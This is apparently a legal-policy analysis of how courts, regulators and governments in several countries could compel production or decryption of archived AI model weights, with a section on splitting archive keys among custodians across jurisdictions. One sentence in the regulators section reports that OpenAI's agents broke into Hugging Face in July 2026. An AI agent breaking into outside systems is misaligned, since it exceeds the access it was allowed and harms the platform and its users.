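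The CLOUD Act doesn't require anyone to decrypt data. It allows agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers, and the one with Britain took effect in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later* explains that these agreements must be "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require decryption nor stop a government from ordering it under its own law. A cloud company without the archive key can therefore comply by handing over the ciphertext.

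### The limit on a British investigator

British investigators faced a greater obstacle when they sought documents from KBR, an American engineering company. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery, suspected KBR's British subsidiary of corruption. A 1987 statute allows the SFO to require people to produce documents and makes refusal a crime. On 25 July 2017, the SFO handed a notice to an executive of the American parent who had come to London for a meeting. The notice demanded documents that the parent held outside the United Kingdom.

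The High Court upheld the Serious Fraud Office's (SFO's) demand because it found that KBR had a "sufficient connection" with the UK, a test that Dechert's *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021) describes. The UK Supreme Court (2021) unanimously reversed that ruling. British statutes are presumed not to govern foreigners' conduct abroad unless Parliament indicates otherwise, and it had not done so in this statute. Parliament had also created a system for requesting evidence from other governments, with safeguards that the SFO's approach would have bypassed. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* concludes that the SFO must use the same procedures abroad as everyone else.

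The ruling protects foreign companies, but a British company would still have to produce documents that it kept overseas. KBR's parent had no fixed place of business in Britain, whereas the Bank of Nova Scotia had an office in Miami, so the two countries' courts differ less than the results suggest.

The statute behind disclosure notices does not expressly apply to foreigners abroad either, so a foreign custodian abroad who received one could probably rely on *KBR*. Parliament did expressly extend technical capability notices to foreigners abroad, which explains how the one reported in Apple's case could have covered customers worldwide.

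Federal law also lets American courts subpoena a US national or resident who is in another country, and a consular official can deliver the subpoena. A laboratory that chose an American living in Geneva as a custodian would therefore have less protection from these courts than it might expect.

### Asking another government for help

If investigators have no power over anyone who can produce the key, they can ask for help from the government of the country where the custodian lives. This is called mutual legal assistance, and treaties usually govern it. The investigators send a request to a central office in their own government, which passes it to its foreign counterpart. Local prosecutors then seek whatever order their law allows, and the evidence returns by the same route. The process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about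 ten months on average to answer a request.

The country receiving the request can refuse on grounds set out in the treaty, such as harm to its security. Its own law also determines what it can compel. If British police wanted an American custodian to decrypt an archive, they would need an American order. The custodian could raise the usual American objections but, under *Balsys*, could not object out of fear of a British prosecution.

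### The Belfast tapes in Boston

The Belfast Project shows how such a request can force an archive to break its promises. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland about the conflict there. Boston College, in Massachusetts, kept the recordings in its library. Because the interviewees were describing serious crimes, an archive in the United States seemed safer than one in Belfast.

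Interviewees received a written promise that nobody would have access to their recordings during their lifetimes without their permission. The library used codes in place of names, and only the librarian and Ed Moloney, the journalist who directed the project, were to have the key. Under Moloney's contract with the college, the guarantee applied only as far as American law allowed, but the form that interviewees signed left out that limit.

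Police in Northern Ireland were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, whom the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had abducted in 1972. In 2011 the British government asked the United States for help under a treaty between the two countries. An American prosecutor subpoenaed Boston College in May for its interviews with two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, and in August for anything else about the murder. The college handed over Hughes's interviews because he had died, but fought the other demands.

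Moloney and the interviewer, Anthony McIntyre, brought their own challenge and lost in July 2012 in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts. The judges held that the treaty gave private people no right to block a request, and that the constitutional right to free speech did not excuse researchers from a criminal subpoena merely because they had promised confidentiality.

The college had more success with its own appeal. The trial judge had read the transcripts privately and ordered the release of 85 interviews under the August subpoenas. In May 2013 the First Circuit held that courts could review whether material requested under the treaty was relevant. It cut the number of interviews to 11. The police received those 11 and, after Price died, Price's interviews as well.

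Prosecutors charged a veteran republican, Ivor Bell, over the murder, but in 2019 a Belfast judge excluded the tapes as unreliable and the jury acquitted Bell. The judge reasoned partly that the false guarantee of secrecy had left speakers free to lie or exaggerate.

A laboratory's promises to its custodians, or to its models, would give no more protection against a valid subpoena than the college's did. The ruling that helped the college would help a laboratory less, because a judge can separate 11 relevant interviews from 74 others, but investigators who received only part of a weights file would generally not have a working model.

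### Decryption in the cybercrime treaties

Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, adopted in 2001, requires members to empower their authorities to order a person in their territory to produce data in that person's possession or control, even if it is stored elsewhere. The official commentary adds that the technical ability to reach remote data does not necessarily amount to control. This reading is narrower than the practical ability standard that some American courts use.

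Article 19(4) requires members to let their authorities order anyone who knows how a computer system works, or how its data is protected, to provide the information needed for a search, "as is reasonable". According to the commentary, this can include a password, but if the password would also expose data that the authorities are not allowed to search, it may be more reasonable to ask for a readable copy of the data they need. A laboratory with one archive key for all its retired models could cite that passage when offering the decrypted weights of a single model instead of the key.

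The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. Article 28(4) repeats the Budapest duty in almost the same words. The convention also provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, whether or not the crime involved a computer. Human rights groups object that governments could use the decryption duty to force engineers to reveal passwords or security flaws. Both conventions leave each country to write the power into its own law, subject to safeguards, so neither lets a foreign police force demand a key directly from a custodian.

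### Direct orders within the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, removes much of the delay when the recipient is a service provider. A judge in France, for example, can send a production order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in Ireland, wherever the provider stores the data. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Penalties for noncompliance can reach 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

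The regulation covers communication services, internet naming services and online services that store or process data for users, including companies based outside the EU that offer those services there. Investigators can generally demand the contents of stored files only if the offence under investigation carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. If a business keeps its data with a cloud company, investigators should normally send the order to the business, but they can send it to the cloud company if doing otherwise might harm the investigation. A provider that faces a conflicting law outside the EU can object, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs the competing interests.

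The regulation expressly creates no duty to decrypt, so a cloud company in Dublin could comply with an order from Paris by handing over ciphertext, as it could with an order under the CLOUD Act.

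## Which powers could reach archived model weights

As of 6 December 2026, no court or government appears to have publicly ordered anyone to produce or decrypt the weights of an AI model. Such an order may exist in secret, since a sealed subpoena or a British notice with a secrecy requirement would not be public. Courts have ruled on demands for AI laboratories' source code, training data and chat logs, and in 2026 the US government twice tried to dictate how Anthropic could offer its models. Anyone predicting how a court would treat an encrypted archive has to reason by analogy from these episodes.

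An order to withdraw a model stops people from using it, but the laboratory keeps the weights. An inspection lets outsiders test the model, usually on the laboratory's own machines. Only an order to hand over the weights gives somebody else a copy, and the laboratory then can't control who runs it. An authority or a private litigant might try any of these routes:

| Route | Who could receive the order | Must the state already have the ciphertext? | Main objections | Nearest precedent |
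|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | Laboratory, cloud company or custodian | Not for an American subpoena | Burden, or for individuals the privilege against self-incrimination | French prosecutors' request for X's recommendation algorithm |
| Civil discovery | The parties, and outsiders by subpoena | No | Relevance, proportionality and trade secrets | A Texas judge's refusal to order OpenAI to produce its source code |
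| Regulators | Usually the laboratory | No | The regulator lacks the power, or testing would be enough | State subpoenas to OpenAI about its security |
| US executive powers | Usually the laboratory | No | The statute doesn't clearly allow the government to take weights | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 |
| UK investigatory powers | Telecommunications operators, or anyone with a key | Yes, or be likely to get it, for a disclosure notice | The archive isn't part of a telecommunications service | The notice to Apple about encrypted backups |

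### Criminal investigations

An American grand jury can subpoena weights without seizing any disks. A laboratory has no privilege against self-incrimination and would struggle to show that the weights were irrelevant. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge must reject a relevance objection if there is a reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. If prosecutors suspected a laboratory of lying about what a model could do, rerunning the model could plausibly help them.

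The laboratory could do better by arguing that the demand was oppressive and offering to restore the model on its own machines for investigators to test. Prosecutors might well accept, because a large model needs expensive processors that few police forces have. Prosecutors who feared tampering would want their own copy, although a hash of the weights published while the model was in service would partly reduce that fear.

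If officers instead seized the disks under a search warrant, a judge could probably use the All Writs Act to order the laboratory to decrypt them, by analogy with the New York Telephone case.

The closest criminal precedent is a French investigation of a recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts people see. In July 2025, prosecutors began investigating whether somebody had manipulated the social network X's algorithm for foreign interference. X said it would not give them access to the algorithm or to real-time data about users' posts, according to Gay Pages SA's *X office raided in France's Grok probe; Elon Musk summoned for questioning* (2026). BHRRC's *France* records that prosecutors later extended the investigation to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over Holocaust denial and then sexual deepfakes. They raided X's offices on 3 February 2026, according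 to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026).

There is no public sign that the prosecutors sought Grok's weights. If they did, the French offence of withholding a key would probably not help them, because encrypting an archive of old versions of Grok wouldn't have helped anyone make the images.

### Civil lawsuits

In American lawsuits, a party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" data that another party controls. A judge can therefore order a laboratory to let an expert test a model without ordering it to surrender a copy. A party can also subpoena the same material from outsiders, including custodians, but a judge may cancel a subpoena that would require revealing a trade secret.

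The ruling most useful to a laboratory came in an antitrust suit. X and xAI alleged that ChatGPT's exclusive place in the iPhone's operating system unlawfully shut out Grok. They wanted OpenAI's source code as evidence that Apple could have integrated several chatbots. OpenAI had already supplied technical documents on the relevant interfaces, and it offered to agree that neither side would rely on proprietary source code.

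On 22 January, in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (N.D. Tex. 2026), Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused X and xAI's request for OpenAI's source code. He held that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it had been, he would have expected X and xAI to try less sensitive material first. Weights are at least as sensitive as source code, so another judge could easily apply the same reasoning to them. But this was an easy case for OpenAI, because xAI was asking for a competitor's secrets that had little bearing on the dispute.

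Copyright plaintiffs have obtained more because their claims concern how the models were built and what they produce. In the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the court allowed the plaintiffs' side to inspect ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room disconnected from the internet, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In another case, a court ordered an AI developer to produce training data. A judge could order weights to be inspected in a similar room, but it would need enough computing power to run the model. Letting experts work on isolated machines at the laboratory would probably be simpler.

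The New York plaintiffs have also obtained a lot of evidence about how older models behaved. They first sought a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later fought an order to produce those 20 million, but the court upheld it on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

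A laboratory facing a demand for a retired model would argue that such logs make the weights unnecessary. This argument is persuasive if the question is what the model said, but less so in the suits over harm to chatbot users. A user's logs show what GPT-4o told that person, but not how it would have answered a differently phrased message or whether another version would have responded more safely. An expert might need to run the retired model to find out. No public ruling in those suits appears to have decided whether a family can obtain a retired model's weights or test the model under a protective order.

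Courts can also stop a laboratory from deleting evidence before they decide who may see it. In May 2025, the New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, one of the rulings covered in Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). By analogy, a judge could order a laboratory to keep a retired model and its archive key without letting anyone open the archive.

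Copyright law may offer a more direct way to take weights. During a lawsuit, an American judge can impound allegedly infringing copies, and after a final judgment can order their destruction. In its complaint, The New York Times asked for models that incorporate its articles to be destroyed. Whether weights count as "copies" of their training material is disputed. In November 2025, the English High Court held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised.

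### What regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the clearest power to examine a model. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply the documentation the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

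Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include them, since some tests require researchers to examine the model's internal workings or retrain it. A laboratory could reply that the Act mentions weights in its exemption for open-source models, so their omission from Article 92 looks deliberate. It could also point out that Article 92 provides for access to evaluate a model, not delivery of a copy. The laboratory has the better argument on delivery, but it might have to let the AI Office's experts work with the weights on its premises.

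The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. The Commission sends the access request to the provider, not to custodians. The Commission doesn't need the ciphertext, because the provider would decrypt the model and host it for testing. The Act doesn't specify whether the provider would be excused if independent custodians refused to open the archive.

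Many archived models may escape these powers because of their age. Providers have until August 2027 to bring a model into line with the Act if they put it on the EU market before August 2025. A laboratory that withdrew such a model before the deadline could argue that the model never had to comply. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not give the Commission the weights.

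American state laws on frontier AI require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. These developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but its usual reporting deadline is 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a right to inspect an archive or obtain a model's weights.

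An incident can still lead to a demand under older powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for more details about model security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice did the same (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Neither subpoena is known to have demanded weights.

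If a later one did, a court would probably ask whether the demand was within the agency's authority, sufficiently definite and reasonably relevant, the standard from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). An agency can meet that standard fairly easily, but OpenAI could still propose that officials test the model on the company's machines.

Regulators have also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights has an exception for cases where the law requires deletion, which would cover a similar order.

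### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused the terms, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026). The government does not appear to have issued an order under the Act.

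Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the powers Hegseth might have used. The priorities power, which officials use regularly, lets the government have its orders filled first for things a company already sells. The government can also require a company to accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

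The Pentagon could have demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions on its use, arguing that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would have replied that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government. He thinks a demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to justify, because the result would look like a new product.

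Neither demand would have required Anthropic to hand over weights. If the Pentagon had asked for them, Anthropic could have relied on a regulation that normally lets companies reject priority orders for an item they don't supply. By analogy with Rozenshtein's argument, a laboratory that sells access to a model but never delivers the file has a good case that the weights are such an item, though the case would be weaker if it had already installed the model on a customer's servers. But the Commerce Department can override the regulation, and the government could try the allocation power instead.

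The Act's history helps the laboratory. A separate title of the 1950 Act allowed the president to requisition property, but that title lapsed in 1953. The surviving power to allocate materials therefore probably does not let the government take whatever it likes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Constitution can require the government to pay for taking a trade secret, so even a lawful seizure of weights might be expensive.

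Under a different title of the Act, officials may inspect records and property to gather information. President Biden used that title in 2023 to require reports on AI companies' training runs, safety tests and model weights, in an order that President Trump later revoked. The title would be a more natural basis for inspecting an archive than for taking its contents.

Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. That would work for contract terms, which the parties can change back, but it would be little use for weights unless the court acted before the laboratory delivered them, because a judge can't be sure the government has destroyed every copy. The Act also protects people from liability for complying with an order, so a custodian who released a key share under one probably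 couldn't be sued for breaking a promise to the laboratory.

*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, September 2026) reported that the Act was due to expire that December. Congress has extended it many times.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order treated giving a foreign national access to the models as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic kept the weights throughout. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly block only foreign users.

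The government was reportedly concerned that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could let users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

The Commerce Department often sends companies confidential letters requiring licences for particular exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this directive's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies two legal weaknesses in it. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, although it had extended controls to weights in a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using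 software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access returned the next day. The withdrawal probably left a court little reason to decide whether the order had been lawful.

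Controls on weights would be on firmer legal ground than controls on remote access, because sending someone a file is a more conventional export. They could also affect how a laboratory manages its keys. US export rules treat decryption keys as "access information", and sending one abroad can require a licence if the sender knows that the key will release controlled technology. A laboratory might therefore need permission before giving a foreign custodian the means to open an archive. These rules restrict who can receive weights or keys from a company, but they don't oblige it to give anything to the government.

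The government has since relied on agreements with laboratories to examine their models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that its framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, so it is unclear which models it covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. On 3 December, laboratories and the leaders of the government's AI task force set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors under a separate, nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A laboratory could let such an auditor test a retired model without handing over the weights.

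### Whether British powers cover an archive

A minister can give a technical capability notice only to a "relevant operator", which here means a telecommunications operator or someone who plans to become one. A laboratory with a chatbot in Britain probably qualifies, though no court has decided the point. The Investigatory Powers Act defines a communication broadly enough to include signals between a person and a thing, so a chatbot that keeps a user's conversations seems to fit.

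A notice might not cover everything the laboratory owns. A notice ensures that an operator can assist with warrants and other authorisations under the Act. Most of these concern communications, and weights stored on the laboratory's own disks are not something a user sent or received. The laboratory could argue that the archive is unrelated to the service that makes it an operator.

An equipment interference warrant, which authorises officials to hack or otherwise interfere with devices, poses a bigger problem for that argument. It can be used to obtain communications or "any other information", which includes weights. If officials had such a warrant for a laboratory's archive, the Act could require the laboratory, as an operator, to take reasonably practicable steps to help. A minister might then claim that a notice could require the laboratory to stay able to decrypt the archive. That claim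 stretches a power designed for telecommunications a long way. The tribunal hearing Apple's challenge may soon decide whether ministers can use notices to regulate a company's security at all.

A cloud company that stores a laboratory's archive is much more clearly an operator than the laboratory is, and the Act's definition of a communication includes "data of any description", which could cover uploaded weights. But the duty to remove encryption covers only protection that the operator, or someone acting on its behalf, applied. If the laboratory encrypted the weights before uploading them, the cloud company could hand over only ciphertext. British officials could then serve a disclosure notice on anyone in the country who had the key.

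Without such a warrant, police could search a British laboratory's premises and require staff to produce electronic information in a form that officers could take away. British regulators can also inspect AI systems in some cases. The Information Commissioner's Office can require a company to let officials enter its premises and examine its equipment. PBS reports that the office is investigating how X and xAI used personal data to develop and deploy Grok. The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable statutory power, and its pre-launch tests of Fable depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

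### Reasons to let a state open the archive

Investigators have the best reason to want their own copy of a model when they suspect the laboratory of misconduct. If the laboratory restores the model, supplies the software and runs the tests, it has several chances to influence the results. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that the weights are genuine, but not that the laboratory has reproduced the filters and instructions used with the deployed model. A bare copy of the weights would lack these too, so investigators would need more than the archive whether they or the laboratory ran the tests.

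If criminals had stolen a model before its retirement and were using it to attack hospitals, defenders could study the archived original to predict the attacks. Officials might not have time to negotiate with a laboratory that was slow to help, or want to depend on it. Trump has said that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, already let the government deal with threats from AI. Experts quoted by Phillips warn that nobody has tested those laws against frontier models.

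*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. This supports protecting weights but doesn't by itself justify taking them. Still, a government that accepted this responsibility would have a reason to take custody of an archive that its owner could no longer protect.

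A bankrupt owner might be unable to protect its archived weights. In an American bankruptcy, the weights would normally become part of the property available to pay creditors, and a court-appointed trustee could demand them from anyone holding them for the company. The trustee's main duty would be to raise money, which could mean selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder. The government can restrict exports and review many foreign purchases, but no American law specifically requires a failed laboratory's models to go to a secure custodian. State custody would fill that gap, though an independent custodian could also fill it.

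### Reasons to keep the weights from it

The weights could be stolen from whoever receives them. Around 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A police force or a plaintiff's expert would usually have weaker security than that agency. Every order that creates another copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, which a court could not reverse.

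Officials might also misuse the power. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that, after Hegseth's ultimatum, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to let the administration "extort American companies". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration's June order created an arbitrary form of licensing, and Just Security noted speculation that the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic. A government that has the weights can also use the model without the laboratory's permission. It could remove the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, and it could retrain the model itself without having to win the legal argument about forced retraining.

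Anthropic, the target of both actions, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The government could use that power without having a copy of the model. Most investigations wouldn't require a copy either, because supervised testing would be enough. The arguments for taking weights are convincing mainly where a laboratory has failed or can't be trusted to run the tests.

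Compelled access could also undermine promises to preserve old models, particularly if officials seized the only copy. It may have a larger effect on laboratories that have made no such promise. If they have no legal duty to keep their old weights, they can avoid future demands for them by deleting them now. Investigators would then be unable to test those models, even with the laboratory's help.

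## Choosing custodians and countries for a divided key

A laboratory that wants to keep its old weights without being able to decrypt them alone can divide the archive key among outside custodians. Investigators would then have to compel disclosure from enough custodians, possibly in several countries, to reconstruct the key.

Dividing the key does not protect weights that also exist unencrypted, such as those of a "retired" model still running for customers. A forgotten backup of the whole key would be just as damaging. Dividing the key also achieves little if the laboratory can recall the shares at will, because it still controls them.

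### How high to set the threshold

A higher threshold makes the key harder for an authority to collect but easier for its owner to lose. Suppose that, over the life of the archive, an authority has a 0.3 probability of compelling any given custodian, each custodian has a 0.1 probability of losing their share, and what happens to one custodian doesn't affect the others. These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

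With a threshold of 3 of 5, the authority gets the key if it compels at least three custodians:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.1323
- exactly four: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0284
- all five: 0.3⁵ = 0.0024

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians out of five. The total is 0.163. The owner loses the key if at least three custodians lose their shares. By the same method, the probability of this is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.009.

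| Design | Probability that an authority gets the key | Probability that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian with the whole key | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.216 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.027 | 0.271 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.410 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Requiring every share to recover a key is risky, even for experts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) divided the key to its 2025 leadership election among three trustees and needed all three shares to count the votes. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his share and the IACR had to annul the election. According to Turner, the IACR then adopted a threshold of 2 of 3 and clearer written procedures. On the illustrative numbers, the lower threshold cuts the risk of losing the key from 0.271 to 0.028 but makes an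 authority eight times as likely to be able to collect it.

A 3-of-5 threshold also helps only if each custodian is more likely than not to escape compulsion. If the authority could compel each custodian with probability 0.7, it would get the key with probability 0.837, and the owner would do better to give the whole key to one custodian.

### When one company can direct the custodians

The calculation depends heavily on the custodians being independent. If one parent company can direct all five, an authority needs to compel only the parent. If it can do so with the same probability of 0.3, its chance of getting the key is at least 0.3, whatever the threshold. For a 5-of-5 key, that is more than 120 times the figure in the table. The custodians can still lose their shares separately, so the owner still faces a 0.410 risk of losing the key and would have been better off with a single custodian.

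Partial control also raises the risk of disclosure, though by less than full control. Suppose the parent directs two of the five custodians in a 3-of-5 design. If the authority compels the parent, it needs only one of the other three custodians, and the probability of compelling at least one is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If it can't compel the parent, it needs all three, and the probability falls to 0.3³ = 0.027. The overall probability of disclosure is therefore 0.3 × 0.657 + 0.7 × 0.027 = 0.216, compared with 0.163 when all five custodians are independent.

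Custodians without a common owner can still be subject to the same legal authority. Five law firms in London are all subject to Parliament's laws, and five foreign banks with New York branches are all subject to US federal courts.

### Who could hold a share

Employees are the cheapest custodians but offer the least protection from a court, which can order the laboratory to have them produce their shares. Dividing a key among staff still guards against theft or one disloyal administrator. A foreign subsidiary offers some added protection, but its parent can usually instruct it to produce its share.

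A law firm would read an order carefully and contest a defective one. But legal privilege mainly protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a key share is not one. In *Fisher*, the US Supreme Court held that lawyers could withhold a client's existing papers only if the client could have withheld them. A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so its lawyers could not rely on one to withhold the share. A client can also normally ask its lawyers to return its property, so the laboratory might still control the share.

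An independent trustee solves that problem if the trust deed says when the trustee may release the share and gives the laboratory no right to demand it. A trust to preserve old models might fail under English law, which generally won't enforce a trust for a purpose rather than for identifiable people unless the purpose is charitable. Jersey and Delaware allow non-charitable purpose trusts. If the laboratory can dismiss and replace the trustees, a judge may decide that it has kept practical control.

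A foreign university, library or bank with no office in the laboratory's home country could be the hardest custodian for that country's courts to compel. A national library might also claim state immunity in a foreign court, though its own government could probably direct it. Some countries restrict what an institution may hand over. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Swiss law makes it a crime to perform certain official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, and these acts can include gathering evidence. Such rules might delay a foreign investigator, but they also give the local government a say over the archive.

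### Eight countries compared

A custodian's nationality and residence affect who can compel them to disclose and the penalties for refusing. The table covers the main powers to compel disclosure in criminal or security investigations as of December 2026. Suspects may have extra rights.

| Country | Can a non-suspect be compelled? | Can a company? | Maximum penalty for refusing | Must a judge approve first? | Can the order be secret? |
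|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Jail until compliance, capped at 18 months for a witness; criminal contempt has no fixed maximum | Not for a grand jury subpoena, though only a judge can enforce it | Sometimes, by court order |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, but it can only be fined | 2 years; 5 in national security and child indecency cases | Usually | Yes |
| France | Yes, if the encryption may have been used in an offence | Yes | 3 years and €270,000; 5 years and €450,000 if complying would have prevented or limited an offence | No; police can make the demand under a prosecutor's supervision | Officials must keep it secret, but a witness usually need not |
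| Switzerland | Partly: a duty to hand over items and to testify, but no specific duty to decrypt | Yes, unless it would incriminate itself | Fine of 10,000 francs | No; a prosecutor can order it | Yes, for a limited time |
| Australia | Yes, if they have a link to the computer and know how it or its protection works | Yes | 5 years; 10 if the warrant concerns a serious offence | Yes, a magistrate | Not usually, but notices to technology providers are |
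| India | Yes, if in charge of the computer resource | Yes | 7 years and a fine | No; a senior home affairs official normally approves it | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | 3 years and S$10,000; 10 years and S$50,000 if the data contains evidence of certain serious offences | No; the Public Prosecutor authorises it | The decryption power has no secrecy rule of its own |
| China | Yes | Yes | 3 years for withholding evidence of espionage, terrorism or extremism | No; the investigating agency approves it | Yes |

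None of these countries fully exempts companies or uninvolved custodians. Switzerland comes closest, and a fine of 10,000 francs would be a minor expense for a frontier laboratory. But Swiss police could still search for a custodian's smart card.

Singapore's law is unusually clear about key shares. It covers information that helps to decrypt data "or part thereof", according to the section reproduced in LawPlayer's *Power to access decryption information*. If prosecutors show that a custodian ever had the share, the court presumes that the custodian still has it. The neighbouring section, which LawPlayer also reproduces, lets police use a computer outside Singapore in some circumstances. Police may therefore be able to get into a key service abroad through a custodian in Singapore who can log in to it.

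In Australia, the ordinary penalty for failing to comply with a disclosure order is five years in prison, a fine of 300 penalty units, or both, according to the text of the law on AustLII. It applies only to someone able to comply, so a custodian whose card the laboratory has revoked should have a defence.

The table suggests two rules for placing the shares of a 3-of-5 key. First, no country should have more than two custodians, so that a government normally cannot collect three shares through its own courts and must ask another government for help. Second, no more than two custodians should live where an authority can silence them, so that any three include at least one who is free to warn the laboratory. The second rule is much harder to follow, because most of the countries in the table allow secret orders.

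### The key holders for the internet's root zone

Since 2010, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, has shared control of the root zone's signing key among people from many countries. The root zone is the top-level directory of the system that turns domain names into network addresses. The key signs records so that computers can check they are genuine. An archive key decrypts data instead, but the custody problem is similar.

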